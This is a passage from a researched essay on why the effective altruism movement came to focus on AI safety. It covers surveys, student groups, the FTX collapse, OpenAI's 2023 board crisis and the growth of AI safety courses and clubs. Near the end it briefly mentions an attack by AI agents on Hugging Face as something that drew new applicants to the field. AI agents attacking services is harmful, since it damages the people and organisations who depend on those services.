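Commenters disagreed with that inference. One asked whether people must study climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. Another pointed out that two out of five is not much evidence of groupthink, and suggested checking instead whether students can give their reasons in their own words. Both objections are good, and the second commenter's test is better than Banerjee's.

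After the vote, Banerjee spent his time and the group's resources encouraging the two AI supporters to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. Even if all five had been equally thoughtful, those two now had a much better chance of becoming highly engaged.

Parts of his account don't support his theory. He later ran a retreat himself, for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, and by his own reckoning convinced none of them to take effective altruism seriously. He also suspected that he was overestimating the influence of facilitators, and that people who become highly engaged mostly had similar views to begin with.

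#### The replies

Another former organiser replied that his experience had been almost identical. He was sure he could have got funding if he had lied and said he prioritised AI safety, though he never tried. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen nothing like this. The Waterloo group was small, ran no introductory course and paid nobody, and it helped students build things such as a cheap air purifier. Banerjee had based his post on Columbia and on conversations with organisers at other selective American universities. Nobody has counted how many groups resemble Columbia's or Waterloo's.

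Jessica McCurdy, whom CEA (2023) lists as the head of its university groups team, wrote that the team had been tracking these problems and that Banerjee was not alone. She said the team most often refused to support a group because its organisers agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding them. Her account is better evidence than one student's story because her team interviewed organisers from many universities. The refusals also show that the Centre was trying to screen for the problem. McCurdy defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about large questions, and rejected Banerjee's claim that they work mainly by stopping people from thinking critically. She agreed that organisers should not expect pay by default.

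MacAskill also replied, saying that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own views was that he might have formed very different ones among different people. He added that groups that want to show success have an incentive to produce AI safety researchers, who are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

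Funders have a similar incentive. One commenter argued that a donor can buy bed nets without recruiting anybody, whereas work on existential risk needs people who will figure out for themselves what to do. A funder of student groups may therefore prefer groups that produce AI safety researchers, even if it thinks malaria is just as important. Students in those groups would then meet more supporters of AI safety than if funders had considered only the importance of each cause.

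### What might attract people to AI safety in particular

In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked respondents how to attract people very similar to themselves. The 126 who answered made such varied suggestions that no single approach stood out. The movement had already attracted all of them, so it also helps to look at students who had barely heard of it.

In 2022, researchers surveyed 938 students at New York University. Only 7.4% could say what effective altruism was. The students read a one-page introduction to it and short arguments for reducing existential risk and for AI safety. The researchers classed 8.8% as especially sympathetic to effective altruism because they agreed with the introduction, wanted to learn more and scored highly on two psychological scales. These students were barely more likely than the rest to find the AI argument plausible (a correlation of .08, where 1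 is a perfect match). Someone who likes the idea of doing the most good may not take to AI safety, at least on first reading.

#### Urgency and personal stakes

A student in New York is unlikely to die of malaria but might die because of AI, if the more worried researchers are right. A student who believes them has a reason to work on AI safety for their own sake and their family's, even if they have no interest in distant generations.

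The New York students' answers give some reason to doubt that fear is enough to draw people in. After reading an estimate that humanity had a one in six chance of going extinct this century, 51.3% of them put the chance at 10% or more. Yet 47.9% of that group did not rate reducing the risk as a global priority. They may have repeated the number they had just seen without being frightened by it. When the researchers asked which causes would make them excited to join the community, reducing extinction risk scored 4.5 out of 7, below improving the long-term future (4.9) and reducing extreme poverty (5.1).

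Urgency may matter more for existing members, since a growing sense that the danger is close could explain why AI's rating kept rising after 2022. But the EA Survey did not ask members whether they were afraid for themselves.

#### Hard technical puzzles

AI safety involves mathematics, computer science and philosophy, and many of its problems have no accepted solution. A commenter on Banerjee's post felt that AI safety had "invaded" the movement without having to prove itself, and thought it was attractive to think about in ways that global health and animal welfare often were not.

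In the 2018 EA Survey, members scored extremely high on "need for cognition", a psychological measure of how much people enjoy mental effort. This may not explain why some choose AI safety in particular, since it is true of members in general and people who enjoy puzzles can also find them in GiveWell's spreadsheets. Among the New York students, those with higher scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, found the one-paragraph argument about AI slightly less plausible (a correlation of −.13). That counts a little against the idea that AI safety appeals to anyone clever, but people can enjoy working on a problem without being convinced by a short argument for it.

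#### A fit with computing students' skills

A programmer who wants to do good may find AI safety easier to enter than vaccine policy. The New York survey partly supports this. Students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more interested than others in a career reducing risks from AI (a correlation of .23), and humanities students were less interested (−.15). All students were told to assume they had the necessary skills, so the difference reflects preference as well as ability. This is one of the clearer results on this list, but a correlation of .23 explains only about 5% of the variation between students.

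Banerjee observed that members who had studied biology tended to go into pandemic prevention, and that committed animal advocates kept working on animal causes, so people do seem to choose causes that suit their background. But he also wrote that all the other highly engaged members he knew had settled on AI safety, whether or not they had a background in AI.

In 2022, most of the New York students were not drawn to AI safety. Across the whole group, it was the least popular of the careers on offer, and reducing extreme poverty was the most popular.

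#### Pay and careers

Student organisers disagreed about how being paid had affected their work. Banerjee said that it had not made him take the job more seriously. Another organiser said that he had at least doubled the time he spent on his group and stopped feeling guilty about it. Neither said that pay had changed his view of AI. A commenter suggested that funding could change organisers' views indirectly. Those who think that funders favour AI safety promote it, and then come to believe in it because promoting something they doubt is uncomfortable.

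Money and jobs could shape members' opinions of AI safety, but there is no direct evidence that they do. The movement's funds shrank after FTX collapsed in late 2022, yet members' ratings of AI kept rising, so total funding does not seem to drive opinions. The number of jobs in AI safety still might. A student choosing a career is bound to notice which causes are hiring. In 2024, newer members were especially likely to say that the 80,000 Hours website and its one-to-one career advice had helped them have an impact.

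#### Status

Banerjee wrote that people at the retreat and at later events had rewarded him socially for saying he cared about AI safety. After he changed his mind, he had to justify himself, while AI supporters did not have to. Another commenter had met a new member of a student group who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause. When asked which cause they actually thought was most important, the student said mental health.

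Two commenters remembered the opposite, saying that senior members had pressed them for their reasons even when they agreed about AI, and one recalled not being taken seriously because their reasons were sloppy. One suggestion was that students and group leaders reward unexamined agreement more than senior people do. The pressure to agree would then be strongest on newcomers, who mostly meet other students. This also fits AE Studio's finding that members overestimate one another's enthusiasm for AI, so newcomers may be conforming to a consensus that is weaker than it looks.

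These are all anecdotes, and people rarely admit to choosing a cause because it made them look good. Status therefore probably matters more than the evidence for it suggests, but nobody can say by how much.

#### A close community

Deeply involved members tend to have stronger ties to other people in the movement. In 2019 Rethink Priorities asked members how many people in the movement they would feel comfortable asking for help. The most common answer was none, but 60.7% of those at the highest level of engagement had more than ten such contacts, compared with 13.7% at the next level down. In 2024, 60.9% of highly engaged members named personal contact as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good over the past year, compared with 17.9% of less engaged members.

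Friendships keep people involved and also result from involvement, so these figures cannot show which comes first. They also aren't specific to AI safety. But community might favour AI safety over other causes because, as MacAskill pointed out in his reply, global health and animal welfare had movements of their own outside effective altruism, while AI safety grew up largely inside it and among the rationalists. A nutritionist can find colleagues and friends elsewhere, but in the 2010s the people who shared a student's interest in AI safety were mostly in one social circle, so joining the field meant joining that circle.

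#### Persuasion by argument

Some people take up AI safety because they find the case for it convincing. Most members of the effective altruism movement say that ideas brought them into it. The people Hurford and Barnett followed from 2015 to 2017 shifted, on balance, towards AI. Rose found that the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer were among the strongest influences on people in longtermist work, with an influence comparable to that of organisations.

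The case for AI safety is not very persuasive when presented briefly. On average, the New York students rated its plausibility at 3.9 out of 7, just below the midpoint, and only 19.2% gave it a 6 or 7. Those who already knew about effective altruism were no more convinced than the rest. However, a few sentences in an online survey explain much less than an eight-week course, and few of the students who knew about the movement had taken one.

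In a related set of studies, researchers measured two traits that might make people receptive. They defined "expansive altruism" as a willingness to spend one's own time or money on distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus" as a willingness to help the larger number even when that feels unfair. In a sample of the American public, 14% scored at least 5 out of 7 on both, compared with 81% of 226 effective altruists. Among the effective altruists, longtermists scored higher on both than those who prioritised poverty. Perhaps longtermism appeals to people with these traits, but one reader pointed out that members may have come to agree with the survey's statements after joining.

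People also find it hard to judge an argument apart from the conditions in which they hear it. Banerjee complained that he had spent five days hearing confident people make the case for AI safety, with no time to read the other side. He did not say the case was wrong, and allowed that AI safety might be the most important problem of the time. Commenters suggested pairing the readings in introductory courses with articles that argue the opposite, and asking newcomers for the best objection to their own view. One commenter had asked several people who worked full time on AI for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none had much of an answer. He could not tell whether they had found the case so clear that they no longer thought the objections worth remembering, or had never looked for any.

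## Who is put off by the focus on AI, 2015 to 2024

People who dislike the movement's focus on AI are harder to study than people who adopted it, because many of them never joined or have since left. Two scandals gave them new reasons to stay away, one in 2022 involving a donor who had funded AI safety work and one in 2023 involving the board of an AI company.

### FTX and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and was one of the most famous effective altruists. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, he wanted to get rich as fast as possible so that he could start giving all the money away. In February 2022 his FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and the fund announced that it could in principle spend up to $1 billion that year.

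By June 2022, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Future Fund 2022). AI received the most grants (76) but less money ($20 million) than preventing and recovering from catastrophes such as pandemics ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety, and a grant of up to $490,000 paid for a nine-week course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students. The fund's list of areas included economic growth and space governance but not global health or farmed animals.

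Some voters distrusted cryptocurrency money even before the collapse. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes the campaign of Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate whose platform included preparing for pandemics. Few locals had heard of him, but they kept seeing his expensive television advertisements, and one resident called him "Mr. Creepy Funds".

FTX collapsed in November 2022. As Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, finding that he had spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments while assuring them it was safe.

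The Future Fund's team, which included Beckstead and MacAskill, resigned within days of the collapse. In their statement, they condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

Members then asked who had known what. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* recounts that in April 2018 early employees of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. When that failed, they resigned together. He was then a trustee of the American branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They warned the Centre about him, but he stayed on its board until 2019.

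In the comments below the resignation statement, one member wrote that almost every movement leader they had asked had advised them to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though none had expected a huge fraud. The commenter's own organisation had accepted a Future Fund grant anyway. Another member had asked leaders about him in 2021 and heard only that the split at Alameda had been hard. These are recollections from the week of the scandal, but they suggest that some leaders knew of serious complaints that did not reach everyone who was praising him in public.

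This damaged the reputation of AI safety because the same donor and some of the same leaders had supported it, though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Bankman-Fried's reasoning also looked familiar to newcomers who had just heard that a small chance of a huge benefit can justify a gamble. One commenter thought he had believed that an altruist should take enormous risks because the worst possible result was to end up with nothing. In fact the result can be much worse, because other people can lose money too, as FTX's customers did. A correct expected value calculation would have subtracted their losses, so the method itself did not justify the fraud. But newcomers still had good reason to ask who would be harmed if a gamble failed.

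### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and OpenAI agreed to take Altman back four days after his dismissal.

Commentators blamed effective altruism for the turmoil at OpenAI before anyone knew the reasons for it. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wondered whether this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down.) Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) called the turmoil the movement's second major crisis in a year.

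Semafor counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to the movement: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Obsolete agreed about Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's central organisations. D'Angelo's ties were to a donor. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and was on the board of Moskovitz's software company. Obsolete found 87 mentions of Toner on the EA Forum, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. The fourth director who voted against Altman was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. So the two effective altruists could not have removed Altman without D'Angelo and Sutskever, both of whom had co-founded companies worth billions.

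The evidence about motives mostly contradicts Armstrong's guess. OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to their decision to remove him. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or warning the people most affected.

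More details came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), Toner testified that the directors had acted because of a pattern in Altman's behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman.

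These complaints were partly connected to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, describes testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Murati said she did not believe he had been telling the truth. Directors who cared about safety would have had reason to worry about such a statement, even if they did not want to slow AI down. The jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But the suit was about OpenAI's turn away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right in 2023.

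By the time these details came out, many people already associated AI safety with a botched attempt to take over a popular company. Tallinn, who had supported the movement's AI work for over a decade, told Semafor that the world should not rely on such voluntary arrangements to govern AI companies.

### What dissatisfied members said

Three weeks after Altman returned to OpenAI, Rethink Priorities began asking members how they felt about the effective altruism community. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports on 398 people who answered between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Respondents' average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 shortly after FTX collapsed.

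Everyone had the chance to explain in their own words why their satisfaction might be low, and 304 people did. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and counted how many people had called each reason very important:

| Reason | Very important | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause prioritization | 22% | Too much attention to some causes or too little to others |
| Leadership | 20% | Particular leaders, poor decisions, lack of accountability |
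| Diversity and inclusion | 19% | Gender, race, age and country, including a few complaints that these get too much attention |
| Scandals | 18% | FTX, OpenAI, sexual harassment and others |
| Focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% | Too much emphasis on these in particular |

The first and last rows mostly count the same answers, so they can't be added to make 38%. Complaints that AI got too much attention were usually counted in both. The other people in the first row mainly wanted more attention for animals or global health, and didn't mention AI. The 16% is about 49 people, or one in eight of everyone who took the survey.

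FTX was a very important reason for dissatisfaction for 13%, and OpenAI was for 4%. The OpenAI figure is small given that the event had been heavily covered in the news only weeks earlier. So neither scandal explains most of the dissatisfaction, although FTX may also have prompted some of the complaints about leadership.

These percentages describe people who had a complaint and were still involved enough to answer. Rethink Priorities recruited them by emailing earlier respondents and posting on the EA Forum. Someone who had left in 2019 because of AI would probably have seen neither the email nor the post. Among those who answered, 39% had become less engaged over the past year and 29% had become more engaged.

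### Satisfaction and plans to stay

The full EA Survey of 2024 found only a small decline in average satisfaction, from 7.26 out of 10 in 2020 to 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, and the researchers could not rule out that it was due to chance. AI's rating as a cause rose over the same period.

Respondents who gave AI a higher priority were more satisfied with the community. This may be partly because people who rate one thing highly tend to rate others highly. But that can't be the whole explanation, because respondents' satisfaction did not rise with the priority they gave to climate change or mental health, and it was lower among those who made global health their top priority than among those who gave it a middling rating. Members who agree with the movement's direction are also likely to enjoy it more.

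About 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years. People who gave AI the lowest rating were slightly less likely to expect to stay, but the answers hardly varied among people who gave higher ratings.

So members who were less keen on AI were less happy, but most of them were not planning to leave. This is some evidence against the idea that the focus on AI was about to drive out a large share of the remaining members, but it is weak evidence about people who had already left. Suppose 200 members gave AI a low priority and the 80 who minded most left before the survey. The remaining 120 would be those who could tolerate the disagreement, and their plans might look much like everyone else's.

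In the 2022 survey, the researchers compared people's plans to stay in the movement with how far they put longtermist causes ahead of near-term ones, and found a correlation of .29. People who leaned towards near-term causes were somewhat less likely to expect to stay, even after the researchers controlled for engagement and other factors. The 2024 analysis instead looked at each cause separately. A member can rate AI fairly highly and still rate malaria well above it, so the gap between the two ratings may predict departures better than the AI rating alone.

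### People who reject the argument

Some people are put off because they don't believe that AI safety deserves so much money and talent, regardless of who works on it. Others find the case for it convincing, or at least plausible, but don't want to belong to the community that makes it. The surveys rarely separate these two reasons, though most complaints about priorities fall under the first and most complaints about leaders, scandals and diversity fall under the second.

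#### Giving up measurable good

In a set of remarks, the philosopher Alice Crary (2024) argues that effective altruism began with an important public focus on extreme poverty and animal suffering, then lost it as prominent members started calling themselves longtermists. She also has two objections that a return to those causes would not answer. She thinks the movement reinforces the status quo because it rarely recommends social change, and that it spends vast sums with little accountability.

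Someone who gives through GiveWell is more likely to object that nobody can check whether AI safety grants work. The best reply is that the movement has added a cause without giving up the measurable ones. GiveWell still pays for malaria nets on a very large scale, and donors who insist on measured results can keep giving to charities that have them.

But FTX made the objection stronger. Donors to AI safety have no trials to look at, so they rely on the judgement of whoever chooses the grants, and several respected people had chosen grants for Bankman-Fried's fund without realising what he was doing. They can point out that professional investors lost $1.7 billion with him, which is a good answer to suspicions of complicity but less reassuring about their judgement, because people inside the movement had been warning one another about him since 2018.

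#### Neglecting the harm AI does now

Many critics think AI is already doing serious damage and that talk of extinction distracts from it. Semafor complained that AI safety had developed separately from the civil society groups already studying invasions of privacy and racial and gender bias in automated systems. Research is also divided. In a network of more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, most links were within a single field, and the connections between the two were fragile.

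The best-known version of this criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their paper, which traces the ambition to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people who build AI, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people now.

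Brennan replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label covers a loosely connected group of beliefs, and questions whether it is informative. It groups people who want to build AGI as soon as possible with people who want to stop it. The origins of an idea also don't determine whether it is true. Some of the first people to worry about AI escaping human control were transhumanists, but that wouldn't make such a system any less dangerous.

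The complaint about present harms does not depend on that history, though. An effective altruist can answer that other people already work on bias and privacy, so an extra dollar may do more for a neglected risk. This is the movement's usual reasoning, and it may well be right for a donor. It works less well for a legislature, which has limited time and may hear much more from well-funded groups about catastrophe than from people denied a job by a faulty algorithm. Some measures would help with both problems, such as having outside testers check a model before its release for racial bias and for an ability to help make weapons.

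### People who accept the argument but dislike the community

In the winter survey of 2023 to 2024, 31% of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas, but only 6% had permanently stopped promoting them. Moss and colleagues warn that people who had cut their ties completely would be unlikely to answer the survey.

#### Bait and switch

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of attracting people with poverty and then steering them towards AI. It relies on Gleiberman's research, and claims that the leaders planned this "in plain sight" on old forums while they used other causes to recruit people.

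A former recruit can believe that AI is the most important problem and still object to having been misled about what they were joining, because being right about AI would not excuse misleading people.

The strongest reply to the charge of bait and switch is that people who came to fund malaria nets could fund as many as they liked, and still can. A shop running a bait and switch does not want to sell the item it advertises. Most members also say they came more for the ideas than for any one cause. Someone who joins to find the best way to help, and later changes their mind about what that is, has got what the movement offered.

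This reply works better for donors than for people who wanted a community or a career. A student who joined a university group because of global poverty could still buy nets, but the organisers' time might go mainly to students who chose AI, as Banerjee's did at Columbia. The simplest remedy is to tell newcomers at the first meeting that many committed members work on AI. This would probably put off some people who care about poverty or animals, as some members fear, but they would find out before they had reorganised their lives around the movement.

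#### A closed circle of experts

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on work by Ahmed and colleagues, who describe the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, or how its members produce knowledge and decide what to believe. They look at four ways the field develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. If many of the same people give the advice, judge the competitions and write the papers, a newcomer may mistake their shared opinion for agreement among independent sources.

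Semafor made the charge more bluntly after the OpenAI crisis, saying the movement had a "strange detachment from practical expertise". It argued, for example, that many AI safety advocates worry that AI will help terrorists make a disease, but rarely consult people who have spent their careers dealing with such threats.

That example is weaker than it sounds. The Future Fund gave $1.2 million to SecureBio, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and paid for a law graduate to do research at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The OpenAI board's removal of Altman is not a good example either, given who else voted for it. But even Obsolete, which defended the movement on that point, said the movement needed more respect for experience and more contact with the outside world.

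The field's insularity can also be defended on historical grounds. When the field was starting, few academics would discuss the subject, so people who wanted to study it had to create their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers escaped academia's baggage this way but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One such strength is outside criticism, since an anonymous reviewer with no ties to the author or the cause will sometimes catch a mistake that a friend would miss.

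#### Closeness to AI companies

In November 2023, people in the technology industry accused the movement of trying to wreck a successful company, OpenAI, while critics of the industry accused it of helping that company. Semafor argued that OpenAI's talk of safety had been good public relations for a fast-moving business, and that the company's own researchers had been able to shape the debate about which risks mattered. Semafor also cited an ethnographic study by researchers at UCLA and Princeton, which found that many of the AI safety community's policy recommendations amounted to letting companies regulate themselves.

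Members who work at AI companies answer that someone who cares about safety should be present when decisions are made. The OpenAI episode is a reason not to rely on that. Two directors with ties to the movement had a formal power that few outsiders have, to dismiss the chief executive, and they lost their seats after using it. As Obsolete pointed out, the non-profit structure could not withstand a charismatic founder backed by Microsoft, a company worth nearly $3 trillion.

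This is only one case, and the board handled it badly. It might have won if it had prepared the staff and explained its reasons. People inside a company can also influence it in ways the public seldom hears about, as when an engineer gets a release delayed by a month for more tests. Critics have another reason for suspicion, since some of the movement's donors own stakes in AI companies.

#### Too few women

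Diversity and inclusion ranked third among the very important reasons for dissatisfaction, but 38% of those who gave reasons mentioned it at some level of importance, more than mentioned any other reason. The category includes complaints about racism, the dominance of Britain and the United States, and the attention given to young people, so the share who specifically wanted more women must be smaller. Rethink Priorities announced the survey on the EA Forum alongside one about harassment, which may have attracted people with these concerns.

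In 2024 men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.24 on average and everyone else at 6.88. There is little sign that AI caused this small gap, which was almost exactly the same size in 2022, before respondents' rating of AI as a cause rose. Men favour longtermist causes slightly more than others do, which might explain a little of the gap. White and non-white respondents did not differ significantly in satisfaction.

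A shortage of women affects who will listen to the case for AI safety, though its supporters can fairly say that the shortage has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A woman who finds the argument convincing but then goes to a meeting of almost all young men may decide to work on the problem somewhere else, or not at all.

#### Distress about catastrophe

People who believe that AI may kill their families within a few years have good reason to be upset. Some of them may avoid the community because they don't want to spend their evenings discussing the danger.

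The EA Survey has no question about this. The closest one is about how involvement in effective altruism as a whole has affected people's mental health. In 2024, 36.9% said it had improved and 14.3% said it had got worse. In 2022, about 16% said it had got worse, so there is no sign that distress grew among members as AI rose in their priorities.

Highly engaged members reported more harm than others (18.3% against 8.9%) and also more benefit (39.9% against 32.9%). On average they are more involved with AI, but they are also more involved with the rest of the movement, including its close friendships and rejected grant applications. A better survey would ask people directly whether they are seriously worried about AI, and would include those who stopped coming to meetings because of that worry.

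## AI safety builds its own ways in, 2022 to 2026

Someone who accepted the case for AI safety but disliked effective altruism had few ways into the field in 2020, because most people working on the problem knew one another through the movement or LessWrong. By 2026 the same person could take an online course, help run a campus club, win a paid research fellowship and find a job without attending an effective altruism event. But members of the movement created many of these routes, and its largest funder still pays for some of them.

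### Courses, clubs and fellowships

The usual first step into AI safety is a reading course. In January 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a curriculum called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which takes about a semester. Each week participants spend around two and a half hours on readings and exercises, then discuss them for an hour and a half in groups of four to six. They don't need to know any machine learning. Cambridge's effective altruism group offered the course online to people anywhere. BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups in Cambridge. It had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and trained 3,500 people in 2024. More than 10,000 people have taken its courses, which have also covered biosecurity.

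Many university clubs teach a version of the same curriculum. In mid-2022 one organiser could name only 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities, most of them effective altruism groups that had added a course on AI. By November 2022 the count was about 30, and in autumn 2024 organisers put the worldwide total at about 70. These counts are approximate because they include only groups the organisers knew about.

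More recent figures cover only parts of the field. Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024 to bring people into AI safety, now supports more than 100 student organisers a semester, up from 15. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Their list of universities that need a group includes New York University, where students surveyed in 2022 found AI safety the least attractive career option.

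Research fellowships take far fewer people. Since late 2021, MATS has supported over 500 researchers, with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. For its coming winter programme, it offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing power and free housing. It reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS picks people who already want to do this work, though, and some of them would have found another way in.

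Other programmes fill the gap between a course and a fellowship. For its 2026 European bootcamps, ML4Good wanted applicants who had already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or university group events, and were aiming for a fellowship or a job. Kairos runs SPAR, which pairs beginners with research mentors. Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500.

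Separate organisations now support effective altruism and AI safety student groups. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used to fund both. It handed its effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and then most of its AI safety groups to Kairos, a change that *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced in July 2025. Kairos had itself split off from CEA, and Coefficient Giving has given it $50 million for two years. A student can therefore join an AI safety club without knowing about effective altruism, even though people from the movement designed the course and funded the club.

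### Students whom effective altruism groups miss

The first good evidence that AI courses reach different people came from the Georgia Institute of Technology. In spring 2022 its effective altruism group ran AGI Safety Fundamentals for 33 participants, about 30 of whom had had no previous contact with the group. The organisers advertised through university mailing lists, promised recent research on deep learning, and gave a free book to everyone who filled in a short form. One organiser thought that "effective altruism" sounded unrelated to computers to the average computer science student.

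About 15 of the 33 said afterwards that they planned to work in AI safety. But the group was less than a year old, so it had had little chance to meet these students in other ways. Plans made at the end of a course also tend to fade. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, which covers Georgia Tech's AI safety group in 2024 and 2025, estimates that fewer than 20% of people who take its introductory course become engaged members. But more than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken the course, so it was still the main way in.

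Running a club may change the organisers' own careers more than anyone else's. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe meeting student organisers at a three-day workshop near San Francisco in May 2024 and then founding a group at the University of British Columbia. Few people in Vancouver worked on AI safety, and organising gave some of the founders their first link to people elsewhere who did. According to *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, the organisers have often gone on to the most impactful careers of anyone in these clubs. A club can therefore be worthwhile even if its audience is small, and a large mailing list may overstate a club's effect.

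To support the case for more clubs, Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. AI safety clubs were so new in 2023 that most of those groups were probably effective altruism groups. The survey is good evidence that student groups matter, but it doesn't show that an AI safety club would have had as much influence.

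News about AI now draws some people into AI safety. Kairos reports that many recent applicants cite Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, or the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face as the reason for their interest. These people did not need an argument about distant generations to become interested. Many of the new applications are weak, but the number of strong ones has also grown, though more slowly.

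Kairos has identified about 80 people who took part in its programmes and then got full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each result by hand. Kairos believes that a large share of them would not have got these jobs without its programmes, partly because many had no contact with any other AI safety programme. It admits that this is hard to be sure of. Still, these people are the best evidence so far that someone can go from a first interest in AI safety to a job in it without going through effective altruism.

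### How far apart the clubs want to be

In summer 2024 organisers from 13 AI safety groups compared what had worked, and about 15 organisers voted on a list of claims at a workshop. Nine disagreed that it was fine to hold social events jointly with the university's effective altruism club, and three or four agreed. Some worried that effective altruism would put off students who were curious about AI, or that the movement's reputation would affect how people saw their groups. Others valued the motivation that effective altruists brought, especially where the same students ran both clubs. One compromise was to hold an occasional joint event and otherwise let each club develop separately.

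The same organisers were much keener to work with AI ethics clubs: eight voted for it and almost none against. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics rarely build on one another's work, so a joint talk on campus might be easier to arrange than a joint research programme. The organisers opposed merging their introductory courses because they thought it would dilute the focus on catastrophic risk.

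Separate clubs still have the bait-and-switch problem. In 2022, organisers were advised to leave "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" out of publicity so that a course would look more mainstream. By 2024, nearly all the organisers who voted thought advertising should mention catastrophic risks. But eight opposed being as truthful as possible even if that meant sounding gloomy, and only three or four supported it. Organisers at the University of Buenos Aires said they played down catastrophe at first and let the readings introduce it gradually. One physics professor came hoping to learn how to reduce bias in her research and found the subject much bigger than she had expected.

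She may well have been glad. But a student who joins a club to learn about deep learning and ends up worrying about extinction has something in common with one who came to effective altruism because of malaria nets and ended up focused on AI. The first student's change in focus is smaller, because the club's name at least mentions AI.

### What people think of the names

Rethink Priorities has tested how the general public reacts to the movement's vocabulary, in three studies it calls pilots. Respondents rated each item on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

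In the first study, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of causes. Each description had a mild and a more provocative version, and each person saw one of the two. For AI, the mild version was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the provocative one mentioned human extinction. Across all the causes, people generally liked the provocative versions less. The wording made a large difference for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but almost none for climate change and pandemics.

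The second study split about 2,100 American adults into three groups, who saw names alone, descriptions alone, or both. People mostly liked the descriptions better than the bare names, probably because many didn't know what the names meant and chose the neutral option. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three groups, while "longtermism" did badly. "Effective giving" was popular as a name but did less well against the other ideas when people read what it involved.

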